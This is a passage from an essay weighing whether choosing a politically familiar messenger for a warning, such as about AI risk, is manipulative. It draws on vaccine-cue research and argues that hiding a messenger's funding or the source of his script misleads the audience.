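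A messenger with relevant funding or past jobs usually does better to mention them early and briefly. This does not require accepting a label they reject, since someone who once took a grant from Coefficient Giving but disagrees with effective altruism can say both. Dropping the movement's name changes only the label, whereas putting humanists in charge, as Williams proposes, would distance the warning from the movement itself because the new leaders would hold different views.

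### Whether choosing messengers manipulates people

Picking a messenger because of the audience's politics can look like manipulation, because the campaigner exploits a bias instead of giving reasons, and the method works equally well for false warnings. The vaccine research partly supports this criticism. In Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021), James Druckman, one of Pink's co-authors, explains that Republicans said they followed the cue because "they would do what they were told". A campaigner who relies on that kind of obedience has not helped anybody understand the danger.

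The usual reply is that a familiar messenger removes an obstacle unrelated to whether the warning is true. In the HPV vaccine experiment, people divided much less when the experts swapped sides, although the arguments stayed the same. Someone who dismisses an argument because she dislikes the speaker's books isn't reasoning well to begin with, and a speaker she likes may get her to consider it. Doctors do something similar when they ask a patient's sister to explain a treatment he has refused to discuss with them.

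The reply is sound when the obstacle is irrelevant, as mere dislike is. But a messenger's funding or dependence on others can be relevant, and then changing the messenger may hide something the hearer needs to know. A conservative who has studied the danger himself adds a second opinion to an effective altruist's warning, but one who reads a speech written by the effective altruist's organisation does not. A campaigner who lets the hearer think this second conservative reached his view independently has misled her, even if every word of the speech is true.

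By this standard, Larsen's advertisement was fair. Trump had recommended the vaccine in his own words, and the researchers only helped more of his supporters hear him. Inviting a Republican senator who already worries about AI to speak to Republicans is fair for the same reason. Paying a popular conservative to recite a script he doesn't believe is unfair, and asking a sincere one to keep quiet about who funds his group is nearly as unfair. One practical test is whether the campaigner could tell the audience why she chose the speaker without losing their attention. She could easily do so if her reason was "He's one of you, and he looked into this himself."
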